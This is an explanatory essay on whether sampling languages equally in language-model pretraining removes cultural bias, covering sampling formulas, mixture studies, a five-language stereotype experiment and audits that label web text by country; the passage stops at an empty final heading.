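# Does sampling languages equally remove cultural bias from language models?

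## Language, culture and the argument against equal sampling

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Researchers call these units tokens and measure amounts of text by counting them. The model learns to predict from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that developers gather mostly from the web, with books, news and reference works such as Wikipedia added. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a computer has the model predict each next token in the corpus and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more probable. Developers don't enter facts by hand, so if a corpus mentions tapas a thousand times as often as arepas, the model will be better at continuing sentences about tapas. In post-training, which covers the later stages, developers use sample answers and rewards to make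 the model follow instructions, reason and respect people's preferences.

Pretraining gives a model much of its knowledge about the world, along with the default assumptions that fill gaps in a user's question. If someone asks for help with a wedding speech without naming a country, the answer will still reflect some country's customs. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that models largely mirror the norms dominant in their training data unless developers tune them otherwise. It notes that a typical corpus contains far more about Christmas than about Diwali. A model has a cultural bias when it has systematically better knowledge of some cultures' facts, norms or values than of others', or systematically prefers them.

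English dominates most training corpora, and developers of multilingual models often correct for this by language balancing: they draw training text so that languages have more equal shares than in the raw collection, usually with a formula that moves the shares part of the way towards equality. Equal sampling is the extreme case, in which every language gets the same share. It is tempting to suppose that this evens out cultures as well. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, argued that it does not. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling language.)

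### What counts as a culture

Hershcovich and colleagues describe culture as the way of life of a group of people, which distinguishes that group from others. They also cite the anthropologist James Spradley, who defined culture as the knowledge people acquire and use to interpret experience and decide how to behave. Plum and colleagues instead describe culture as a process in which people keep creating and disputing social meaning. None of these definitions gives engineers a way to sort web pages by culture.

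Researchers use proxies, measurable stand-ins for culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) divides them into demographic proxies, such as religion, region, age or language, and semantic proxies, such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. Balancing a corpus requires a demographic proxy, because developers have to sort texts into groups before they can compare the groups' shares. The cultural group is the unit they choose, usually a country, region, dialect or community. All of these units are imperfect. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at 57 papers on culture in NLP and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy. Many of the papers conceded in their limitations sections that nations are not culturally homogeneous.

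### Where language and culture come apart

Spanish passed 640 million potential users in 2026, according to *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026), a news agency report on the yearbook of the Instituto Cervantes, which promotes Spanish on behalf of Spain. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in the Oaxacan countryside or someone ill in Buenos Aires. These people share most of a language, but their clinical norms, health beliefs and available resources differ a good deal.

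Survey data also show that countries that share a language can differ in culture. The World Values Survey, which interviews people around the world about their beliefs, produces a map of countries with two axes. According to its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the other measures how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. On a preliminary version from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm (IFFS, 2020), Spain is in a Catholic European group with France and Italy, apart from Latin America. The same map has an "English-speaking" group that includes the United States, Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Nigeria and Ghana, where English is the official language, are in the "African-Islamic" group.

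For Arabic, Hershcovich and colleagues cite a model for the Algerian dialect that classified the sentiment of texts better than both a multilingual model and a general Arabic one. This result concerns dialect more directly than culture, though dialect is one way people show where they belong.

The opposite case is a fairly uniform culture with several languages, and Hershcovich and colleagues give the Nordic countries as an example. Their source is weaker than the citation makes it look, because *It's Basically the Same Language Anyway* (Sahlgren, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) is an opinion piece in favour of a joint Nordic language model. It asserts that there is arguably no significant difference in culture, politics or economics between the countries, but gives no data. It also stresses how alike the Nordic languages are, which rather weakens the example.

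Puranen and Brunkert (2026) provide better support in *Nordic Political Culture*. They used World Values Survey answers to score how far people regard free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women as essential to democracy. The Nordic countries all scored between 8.83 and 9.14 on a ten-point scale. Every country in the comparison averages above 7, so the narrow range is a little less impressive than it sounds, but the Nordic respondents stand out on trust as well, with 55% trusting other people, against 22% worldwide. Puranen and Brunkert also describe how migration and globalisation are making each country more diverse.

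GLOBE's *Nordic Europe*, a profile from a research project that compares societies' cultural practices, puts Finland in the same cluster as Denmark and Sweden. Yet nordics.info's *Language and the Nordic Region* explains that Finnish belongs to the Uralic family, with Estonian and Hungarian, and is unrelated to Danish or Swedish. Even the Scandinavian languages are not quite interchangeable. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Does the Nordic language community exist?* (2021) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 to 25 and found that in several countries large proportions did not find it easy to understand one or more of these languages.

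Equal sampling looks like an odd way to treat cultures equally. It would give the Nordic countries, which have five national languages, five shares of the corpus, and the whole Spanish-speaking world only one share.

### Four dimensions of culture

Hershcovich and colleagues divide the ways culture enters text into four dimensions. One is linguistic form and style, or how people say things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, but an English speaker would find that rude and ask a question instead. Another is common ground, the knowledge that members of a culture can take for granted in each other. It includes the concepts they use to divide up the world (a Danish *kop* may be an English cup or a mug) and their common sense about social matters, such as how a wedding proceeds and why.

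Aboutness concerns which topics people care to write about. Researchers who test whether software can detect opinions have often used beer reviews, which mean little in a culture where nobody drinks beer. Hershcovich and colleagues contrast a dataset made up of requests for pizza with a later one in which native speakers chose the concepts and images, so that it tests whether a model recognises the Indian snack *vada*. The last dimension, objectives or values, covers what people think is good and worth pursuing. Where religion forbids alcohol, beer reviews may be offensive as well as irrelevant. Researchers also have their own values, and those who build software to summarise text, for example, assume that shorter is better.

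A corpus can represent one dimension of a culture well and another poorly. For example, a large collection of Hollywood subtitles translated in Buenos Aires would teach a model a lot about the form of Argentine Spanish but next to nothing about what Argentines know, discuss or value. Counting that collection as Argentine text would balance the training data only in linguistic form.

### The argument, step by step

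The case against equal sampling takes up only a few sentences of the paper, in a passage on the limitations of training methods. The core of it is that "even if we sample languages equally, cross-cultural disparity persists". Spelled out, with one step that the passage leaves unstated, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Methods that balance languages take no account of culture.
2. The text of a given language comes unevenly from different sources.
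3. Different sources carry different cultures, so the text is uneven by culture as well.
4. A model serves a culture worse when the corpus holds less of that culture's text. (This is the unstated step.)
5. Therefore a model that learns from equally sampled languages still serves some cultures worse than others.

A little arithmetic shows why balancing languages cannot repair the imbalance inside them. Write P(ℓ) for the share of language ℓ in the corpus and P(c | ℓ) for the share of cultural group c within that language's text. The group's share of the whole corpus is then

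P(c) = Σ P(ℓ) × P(c | ℓ),

where the sum runs over all languages. Language balancing changes P(ℓ) and leaves P(c | ℓ) alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Spanish makes up 5% of a corpus, and that 60% of the Spanish text comes from Spain and 6% from Argentina. Spain's Spanish text is then 3% of the corpus and Argentina's 0.3%. Now raise Spanish to 20%. Spain goes to 12% and Argentina to 1.2%, so both have four times what they had, and Spain still has ten times as much as Argentina.

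In this example, Argentina still gained, including relative to every culture whose language lost share. The premises imply only that some disparity remains after equal sampling, and it could be much smaller than before.

Hershcovich and colleagues then propose applying the same principles to cultures instead of languages. Developers could sample by cultural group, or use a method such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst. They warn that giving too much weight to knowledge shared by all cultures could make those cultures more alike, and they insist that nothing substitutes for more text from minority cultures.

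### What would refute it

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* is a survey and position paper. It does not include an experiment that trains a model on equally sampled languages and measures how it treats different cultures, so its claim that bias "persists" is an inference. The strength of that inference depends on its premises, which are of different kinds.

Language balancing methods do not take culture into account, which a reader can confirm by checking what goes into the calculation. The only exception would be a method that also sorted texts by source or region.

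Counting can show whether a language's text comes unevenly from different sources, but only for one language at a time. Sahlgren and colleagues give such a count for a Swedish corpus from the National Library of Sweden. Newspapers supply 90 of its 104 gigabytes, social media and government texts supply 5 each, and Wikipedia supplies 2, so the premise of uneven sources holds for this corpus.

The step from sources to cultures is shakier, and the paper makes it with just the words "and hence". The Swedish corpus is very lopsided by source, but its newspapers may nearly all come from Sweden. If the cultural groups are countries, there might be hardly any imbalance. If they are regions, classes or immigrant communities, there could be plenty, since newspapers choose which people and events to cover. The evidence is stronger for English. Hershcovich and colleagues cite an audit of C4, a widely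 used collection of English web text, which found it skewed towards US government institutions and mainstream US media. To refute this step for a given language, one would have to show that its sources are uneven but its cultural groups have balanced shares.

The argument also assumes that a model serves a culture worse when it has less text from that culture. Hershcovich and colleagues support this elsewhere in the paper by noting that standard training maximises average performance over all examples, and a small group barely affects the average. Still, a model might learn about Argentina from English text or from Madrid newspapers. The direct test is to train two models on the same languages in the same amounts and vary only the mix of cultures within each language. If the gaps between cultures were the same in both models, the assumption would be wrong, and the conclusion would not follow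 even if the argument's claims about the corpus were true.

The proposal to balance by culture needs its own test of whether the methods still help when the groups are cultures. The paper says only that such methods "could potentially" reduce cultural biases.

Later reviews point the same way but do not settle the question. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that wider language coverage does not remove disparity by itself, and that multilingual ability is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. However, coverage means the number of languages a system or test includes, not each language's share of the training data.

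### The case for language as a proxy

People who balance corpora can fairly reply that every text has a language, which software can identify across billions of documents with little compute. Bui and colleagues, who warn against confusing language with culture, grant that language is always present while richer cultural context is frequently missing. They also call language the dominant proxy for culture in multilingual NLP. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 375 papers and concluded that builders of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on social science theories of culture, possibly giving up depth for scale and convenience.

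Some evidence supports using language as a proxy for culture, although the method's popularity shows only that it is convenient. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that models tend to show weaker cultural understanding for languages that make up little of their training data, a shortage that language balancing addresses. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) put 20 requests for advice, without cultural cues, to five open models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another AI model assign each one to a culture. That model assigned most answers to the culture associated with the question's language, so text in a language evidently carries cultural content. However, the experiment could not detect cultural differences within a language, because it used only six cultural categories for the six languages.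 An answer originally in Portuguese could be labeled Latin American, but not Brazilian or Bolivian.

*Language over Content* (2025) traced the internal paths a model uses to process questions. Questions about different countries shared many paths when they were in the same language, but the overlap dropped sharply when the same country was asked about in different languages. Between Korean and American English, the overlap score was 0.01 or 0.02 for each of seven countries. Defenders of language balancing can take this as proof that language is what needs work, but it is just as consistent with a model that handles Mexico much as it handles Spain.

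The strongest version of the reply is that, although the text within a language is uneven, the gaps between languages are larger and far easier to close. That may well be right for Icelandic, where one small country writes nearly all the text, so a text's language largely identifies its country. It is much less convincing for English, Spanish or Arabic.

Results from *CultureScope* (2025) fit this division. It tested models on Chinese culture and Spanish-speaking cultures, with questions in English and in the local language. Many models did better in Chinese than in English on Chinese culture, but every model did worse in Spanish than in English on Spanish-speaking cultures. Perhaps Spanish training text covers so many countries that models confuse their cultures. But some of the models had also been trained on larger Chinese corpora, so the problem might instead be too little Spanish text,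 which balancing languages would fix. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the same amount of Spanish text to two models' corpora, with countries in their existing proportions for one and in equal shares for the other.

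## How languages are sampled equally and what this improves

Language balancing starts with a count. If language ℓ has n_ℓ tokens in the raw collection, developers draw training text from it with the probability

P(ℓ) = n_ℓ^α / Σ n_k^α,

where the sum runs over all languages k, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developers choose in advance. With α = 1 every language keeps its raw share. With α = 0 every term equals 1, so all languages get the same share. Many papers write the formula with a temperature τ instead, which is simply 1/α, so a higher temperature means more even shares.

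If a collection has 900 billion tokens in one language, 90 billion in another and 10 billion in a third, their raw shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. At α = 0.3, a common choice, the shares become about 57%, 28% and 15%. The largest language then supplies about four times as much text as the smallest, instead of 90 times as much.

Whether languages are sampled equally depends on the unit used to measure the text. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, point out that the same sentence may take several times as many tokens in a small language as in a large one, because most software for splitting text into tokens suits large languages better. Equal token shares would therefore give the small language less content. They adjusted their software until translations of the same text took a similar number of tokens in each of their 17 main languages.

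Equal sampling also depends on accurate language labels. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) cites a severe case of mislabelling in mC4, a widely used collection of web text in about a hundred languages. Only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages.

Developers can apply the formula to any groups they can label. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) applies it to Chinese dialects in speech recognition, where sampling by raw share would train a model mostly on standard Mandarin. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026), a speech recognition project for Singapore, repeats the smaller datasets within each language until they match the largest one, then balances the languages. Although these groups are datasets rather than cultures, the project shows that balancing within a language needs no new mathematics.

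### Early results

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced the model XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. To choose its sampling rate, they varied α in a 100-language version of its predecessor, XLM. Raising α improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. They judged 0.3 the best value overall.

They also found that adding languages to a model of fixed size leaves less capacity for each one. When they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. They called this the curse of multilinguality and found that it was weaker in larger models.

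A year later, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, called the choice of sampling rates "a zero-sum game". A model trained too often on a small language may overfit, learning the particular texts instead of the language, while a model trained too rarely on a large language learns it badly. They tried α = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 and also settled on 0.3 as a reasonable compromise. Both teams chose 0.3 because it produced good average scores on the tests and models of the time, not because they were looking for a fair distribution.

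### Why repetition limits the method

A larger share does not create new text. Suppose the model in the example reads 300 billion tokens during training. Equal sampling gives each language 100 billion, so the model reads the smallest language's 10 billion tokens ten times and only a ninth of the largest language's text.

Real collections are far more lopsided. Chung and colleagues report that mC4 has over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. With mT5's settings, training a model on a trillion tokens takes more than 100 passes through the text in the smallest languages. This repetition wastes computation and makes the model more likely to memorise private material. It also causes overfitting, though researchers could easily have missed this in the early studies. At α = 0.3, Chung and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting on Yoruba in the smallest of three models, a little in the next, and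 clear overfitting in the largest, which had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). When they trained the smallest model for longer, it overfitted as well.

Repeating text a few times in training does little harm. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the benefit of repeated text fell quickly after about four passes, and it allows six passes in its own training.

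UniMax, the method of Chung and colleagues, replaces α with a cap on the number of readings. It goes through the languages from smallest to largest, giving each an equal share of the budget that remains. If that share would take a language over the cap, the language gets only as much as the cap allows, and the rest goes to the larger languages. In the example, with a cap of four, the smallest language gets 40 billion tokens, and the other two split the remaining 260 billion equally.

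| Method | Largest (900 billion) | Middle (90 billion) | Smallest (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares (α = 1) | 90%, read 0.3 times | 9%, read 0.3 times | 1%, read 0.3 times |
| α = 0.3 | 57%, read 0.2 times | 28%, read 0.9 times | 15%, read 4.4 times |
| Equal shares (α = 0) | 33%, read 0.1 times | 33%, read 1.1 times | 33%, read 10 times |
| UniMax, cap of four | 43%, read 0.1 times | 43%, read 1.4 times | 13%, read 4 times |

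The smallest language does about as well under UniMax as at α = 0.3. UniMax helps mid-sized languages, which have plenty of text and no longer get less than English just because the web has even more English. mC4 has 70 times as much English as Chinese. mT5's settings reduce that to 3.4 times, and UniMax gives both languages the same amount as long as the Chinese text stays under the cap.

On a question-answering test with questions by native speakers of nine languages, UniMax beat both raw shares and α = 0.3 on average at all three model sizes. English made up 47.7% of the training text with raw shares and about 1% with UniMax, yet the English score was only 1% better with raw shares. Chung and colleagues attribute this small difference to what the model learned from other languages. They also gave every model extra training on question-answering examples in each language before the test,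 which may have hidden some of the harm to English.

The paper ends by questioning its own premise that language is the right unit to balance. It suggests taking the number of speakers into account, though that would not balance the representation of countries that share a language.

### What the trade-off looks like now

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters with different proportions of English. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less text in the other 29 languages, prediction in those languages stayed stable until English reached about 40% and then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, prediction in those languages hardly worsened, even with English at 60%. So a small language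 needs enough text in absolute terms, and its share matters mainly because training budgets are always limited in practice.

Foroutan and colleagues also compared raw shares with α = 0.3 while increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400, keeping English at 40% of the text throughout. With raw shares among the other languages, the models performed about as well with 400 languages as with 25. At α = 0.3, prediction error rose as more languages were added. They attribute this to text quality, since the smallest languages often have the noisiest web pages and flatter sampling includes more of them. They advise spending money on collecting and cleaning text in small languages before spending it on elaborate balancing.

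With 25 languages, their models averaged 50.1% on English benchmarks under raw shares and 43.2% at α = 0.3, although both were trained on the same amount of English. The researchers think the extra German and French under raw shares helped with English. But the two models predicted English text almost equally well, so the cause of the seven-point gap is unclear.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs to derive a formula for how much a model and its corpus must grow to take on more languages under even sampling without the model getting worse at any of them. To serve four times as many languages, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which comes to nearly four times the computation. Each language then needs about 32% less text, because learning one language helps the model with others. Training on a UniMax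 mixture made models less efficient in each language than training on that language alone, and the loss was largest for English. For Hindi and Swahili, repeating the same text many times brought diminishing returns. The formula does not account for repetition, so it is probably too optimistic for languages with very little text.

The clearest side-by-side comparison is in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a small model focused on Russian. Its developers trained test models on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text. Moving from raw shares to α = 0.7 raised English perplexity by about 1%, from 7.37 to 7.47, and lowered Telugu perplexity by 8%, from 3.86 to 3.55. Moving further towards equal sampling, to α = 0.3, lowered Telugu perplexity by a similar proportion, to 3.22, but raised English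 perplexity much more than the first step had, to 8.42.

UniMax did badly in the same comparison. English perplexity rose to 8.68, while Telugu stayed at 3.87. This may be due more to the test than to the method. Wikipedia is small, so training on 50 billion tokens of it probably repeats a lot of text even at raw shares. A cap of six passes through the text then leaves the small languages little room to gain.

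Equal sampling can also hurt languages in the middle, which have a moderate amount of text. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) studied a later stage, in which researchers adjust a finished model so that it handles different languages in more similar ways. Uniform sampling at this stage lowered the middle languages' scores by 0.6 points, and a method that kept changing each language's share during training halved that drop.

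No mixture of languages is best for everyone. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) weights each language by how much the developer cares about it, then looks for the shares of training text that minimise the weighted error. At the best mixture, adding a little more text from any language would reduce the weighted error by the same amount. Even a developer who cares equally about all languages would not usually choose equal shares, because some languages are harder to learn and some benefit more from text in similar languages.

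### What recent open models do

Developers of open multilingual models have mostly not come close to sampling languages equally in pretraining. Bergmanis and colleagues report that about half of the training text for EuroLLM, a model for European languages, is in English and 27% is in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. All other European languages together make up 9%.

Their own model, TildeOpen, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times, but that still left 17 times as much English as Latvian. So they also varied each language's share of the data during training. Training began with a short phase of equal shares, used more natural shares for about two thirds of the run, and returned to equal shares for the final quarter.

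The results suggest that balancing helps most with a model's command of the language. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in Latvian text by TildeOpen, about three in text by EuroLLM, and almost ten in text by Gemma 2, a Google model of similar size. Only two editors reviewed each language, but differences in taste are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. TildeOpen also came first on tests of grammar and reading comprehension. But on translated American tests of knowledge, it did no better than two other European models, and Gemma 2 beat all three.

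School exams from European countries, in their original languages, are the nearest thing in this comparison to a test of local cultural knowledge. TildeOpen scored 66.6% on them, about four points more than the other two European models but less than Gemma 2, which scored 71.2%. The models also differ in their corpora, filters and sizes, so the comparison can't show how much of any gap comes from sampling.

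In the same corpus, a language's share is a poor guide to its content. To keep out Russian state propaganda, Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the Russian documents by topic and removed clusters with keywords on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. This changed what the Russian text is about, but the sampling formula would give nearly the same shares with or without the removed documents.

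Gamayun's developers kept each language's raw share of their chosen corpus because English and Russian mattered most to them. English made up about 37% of the text in an early stage and about 70% later. The model caught up in English with one trained on at least 70% English from the start, and stayed ahead of it in the other languages. However, it was also trained on more text in those languages, and the later stage used better text. Foroutan and colleagues tested the order of languages separately and found that it made no lasting difference to non-English languages, so the schedule may explain little of the gain.

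Fully equal shares are easier to achieve in post-training, where the datasets are much smaller. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small open model for European languages, compared three language distributions for this stage and chose equal shares, repeating examples for languages that had fewer.

### A test with five European languages

The mixture studies vary the languages' shares, but they report prediction error and general benchmarks, not cultural bias. Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing equal mixing directly, in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* They trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on all five in equal parts, drawing 20% of its text from each of the other models' corpora. They trained every model on 52 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, so the mixed model saw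 about 10 billion tokens of each language. The single-language models had 2.6 billion parameters. The mixed model had the same design but a larger vocabulary, which brought it to 2.8 billion.

Nie and colleagues scored the models on two American tests of stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of almost identical sentences, one about a disadvantaged group and one about a more advantaged group. A model without bias would assign the stereotyped version a higher probability in exactly half the pairs. BBQ consists of short scenes with multiple-choice questions. In one scene, a white man and an African American woman have a minor car accident and start shouting at each other in the road, and the question is who stayed in the car. The scene doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Other versions of the scenes contain the answer. The researchers machine-translated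 both tests, and fluent speakers checked a sample of the CrowS-Pairs sentences in each language.

In all five languages, the mixed model's preferences on CrowS-Pairs were closer to an even split than those of the matching single-language model, and its overall accuracy on BBQ was higher. Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training effectively reduces bias. These results are evidence for mixing languages, and the comparison is unusually well controlled because the models were nearly the same size and were trained on the same amount of text.

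However, the mixed model was also weaker. It did worse than the single-language models on BBQ questions whose answer was in the text. Nie and colleagues suggest that mixing languages made it more cautious. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, it scored 27% to 30%, while the single-language models scored 32% to 35% and guessing would score 25%. A model that has barely learned to understand text will not have learned many stereotypes either, and that alone will move its choices on CrowS-Pairs towards an even split. This explanation is hard to rule out because the mixed model had only a fifth as much text in each language.

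Another gap in the design is that Nie and colleagues compared equal mixing only with no mixing. The benefit, if it is real, might come from having several languages in any proportion. Training a seventh model on the same five languages in their raw, unequal shares would have settled this.

The choice of languages also limits the result. All five are European and have plenty of text on the web, so the researchers could mix them equally without the heavy repetition of text that Yoruba would need. As Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the languages are also similar enough that stereotypes may pass easily between them. Adding Hindi or Swahili could reduce bias more, because the texts would contradict each other more often. It could also reduce bias less, because the model would learn less from each language about the others. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

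The translated tests measure bias less well than they appear to. They contain stereotypes that matter in the United States, so a model could do well on them in Italian and still repeat prejudices Italians have about each other. The reviewer for Spanish found that 16 of 58 sentences translated by the service the researchers chose no longer contained any bias. The English original is also in doubt, since Nie and colleagues cite an audit that judged 97% of CrowS-Pairs inadmissible.

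Stereotypes about social groups are only one part of cultural bias. Neither test measures whether a model can accurately describe a wedding in Oaxaca, or whether it treats Spain's customs as the default for everyone who writes in Spanish. The experiment treated Spanish as a single category, so it cannot show whether equal sampling leaves disparities between cultures that share a language.

Earlier research is also mixed. Nie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharon Levy and others, which found that older multilingual models tended to favour the groups dominant in each language's culture. The biases seem to have stayed specific to each language rather than cancelling out.

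*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) lists several of the better tests now available, including SeeGULL Multilingual, which covers stereotypes tied to particular places in twenty languages. The paper notes that stereotyping varies across languages with no single pattern, and that experiments on reducing bias in multilingual models are still comparatively scarce.

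## Measuring which cultures each language's text represents

Equal sampling draws at random from the text available in each language, so it preserves the mix of cultures in that text. Checking whether a corpus is balanced by culture therefore requires measuring this mix separately for each language. An audit does this by sorting a language's documents into cultural groups and counting them. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the groups and deciding which group each document belongs to.

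### Choosing the groups

Hershcovich and colleagues describe a range of ways to group people by culture. At one extreme, each individual is treated separately, which preserves all the variation but may invade people's privacy. At the other, all Spanish speakers form one group, which ignores the cultural differences between Madrid, Oaxaca and Buenos Aires.

A label that combines a small town, a religion and an age range could be enough to identify who wrote an anonymous post, even if more than one person fits it. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of datasets for detecting hate speech, reports that public datasets of social media posts usually leave out users' locations for privacy reasons. To find out which countries the posts came from, the researchers had to obtain the posts' identification numbers, in some cases by writing to the datasets' creators,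 and look up the locations themselves. They published only totals by country.

Countries are the usual compromise for representing cultures, partly because population statistics also use them. An auditor can therefore compare a country's share of the text with its share of the speakers. Tonneau and colleagues pair each country with a language, which separates Canadian text in French from Canadian text in English without extra work. They point out that even these pairs represent diaspora communities poorly, because their members often mix the cultures of the country they left and the country they live in.

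A group also needs enough text to measure. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) analysed the topics of a language–country pair's text only if the pair had at least 500 usable documents, and 6,332 pairs qualified. A developer building a model for Mexican schools might reasonably want to divide Mexico into states, but for a general model in a hundred languages, countries are about the smallest groups the available labels allow.

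### Choosing a label

The easiest way to label a document's country is by its web address. Al Ghussin and colleagues did this for FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text with 30.9 billion documents between them. Their software first checks the address for an explicit country setting. If there is none, it checks a table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites, which they built from earlier copies of the web, then hints such as "/jp/", and finally country endings such as .de or .br. It ignores endings like .tv and .io, which sites use all over the world, and it never reads the text. The method found a country for 26% of the documents.

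Such labels often disagree with other evidence of where a page comes from. These other sources can also conflict. For example, an Egyptian recipe in Arabic may sit on a French company's server under a .com address, while the page's settings list Egypt as its intended region. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of their labels with the server's location and the region declared on the page. Among their most confident labels, only 22% matched the server's country and 41% matched the declared region. All three differed in 14% of cases, compared with 33% for the weakest labels. They advise using the labels as weak evidence for audits and never as proof of where an author lives or which culture they belong to.

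The missing 74% can also distort the count. Going by web address, the largest language–country pair in the collection is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of English from the United States. This is probably because British sites often use .uk addresses, while American sites mostly use .com, which doesn't identify a country.

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) measured the varieties of English in six pretraining corpora and found mostly American English. The study counted 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms. It also introduced a tool that looks up how often each run of two to five words in a text occurs in American and in British books, then adds up the evidence. By this broader measure, the American share ranged from 72% in Wikipedia to 80% in a corpus of books. The tool correctly classified 93% of 1,500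 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, but news from two national outlets is probably easier to tell apart than ordinary web text.

Text can be labelled by dialect without knowing its web address, but this label has only two values. British spelling is standard in Indian and Nigerian schools and newspapers, so text from Lagos would mostly be labelled British. Tonneau and colleagues note that software for recognising dialects is scarce in languages other than English.

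A publisher's country is more reliable when someone has looked it up. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compiled the web addresses of 640 state media outlets, ranging from editorially independent broadcasters like the BBC to outlets under government control. They checked every address by hand and searched the FineWeb collections for matching pages. Russian outlets supplied 8.3 million pages in English, British outlets 6.4 million and Chinese outlets 2.4 million. An audit by language would count all of these just as English. However, state media make up well under 1% of English web pages, and nobody has a comparable list for the millions of shops, blogs and forums that make up most of the rest.

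The last option is to label a text by the places it describes. This works even when the address is missing or useless, but it records the text's subject rather than its origin. A British travel blog about Oaxaca would be labeled Mexico. Li and colleagues found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. Labeling by place described would put both sides' articles under Crimea, and only the publisher's country would separate them.

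For factual knowledge, recording which place a text describes may be enough, because a model can learn what people in Oaxaca eat from a careful foreigner's account. For values and ways of speaking, who wrote the text matters much more. An audit that records only one of the two should specify which, because a corpus can contain a lot of text about a country but very little written by people from there.

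### How *The Culture Funnel* labelled its texts

*The Culture Funnel*, by Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs (2026), is the most detailed audit of which places training text describes. To study pretraining data, they sampled about 860,000 documents of up to 5,000 tokens each, in 80 languages, from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of 7.18 billion web documents.

The researchers used Command A, one of Cohere's own models, to give each document several labels, including its subject area, such as law or medicine, and its kind of cultural content. The kinds were knowledge (festivals or foods, for example), shared preferences and values, dynamics (how people behave in a particular situation), and bias in the form of stereotypes. There was also a category for weaker signals, such as a local currency, and one for no cultural content. Under the instructions, a language didn't count as culture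 by itself, so a request to talk in Korean has no cultural content, but a request for help with a formal email to a boss in Korea does.

The model also had to name a country or region if the text depended on that place's culture. If the text only mentioned a place as a fact, the correct label was "Unknown". The labels therefore reflect what a text describes, not where it was written.

By these labels, 65% of the CulturaX documents had some cultural content, far more than in the standard post-training datasets the team also examined. The share was 88% for the humanities and arts and 87% for the social sciences, but 17% for technology and 15% for the sciences.

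To check the labels, Sahu and colleagues had three native speakers label each prompt in a sample that covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Chinese in both scripts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Label | Agreement among the annotators | Agreement between the model and most annotators |
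|---|---|---|
| Kind of cultural content | 0.24 to 0.57 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| Place | 0.47 to 0.94 | 0.49 to 1.00 |

Agreement on place was lowest in Korean. In every other language, it was at least 0.71 among the annotators and at least 0.85 between the model and the annotators' majority label. Places are therefore far easier to label than culture. Trained native speakers also disagreed about culture, so the difficulty of labeling it isn't mainly due to the model.

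The check is weaker than the high scores for place suggest. The score appears to compare only whether a text has a place or not, so confusing Peru with Bolivia would not lower it. The annotators also labelled short prompts that volunteers had written for post-training, whereas web pages are longer and may deal with several countries. In a further check, the model assigned 68% to 100% of the questions from four cultural tests to the category that Sahu and colleagues expected. But the examples in the model's instructions came from the same four tests, which probably made the task easier.

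The country counts are therefore likely to be roughly right, but differences of one or two percentage points are too small to rely on heavily.

### What an almost equal sample contained

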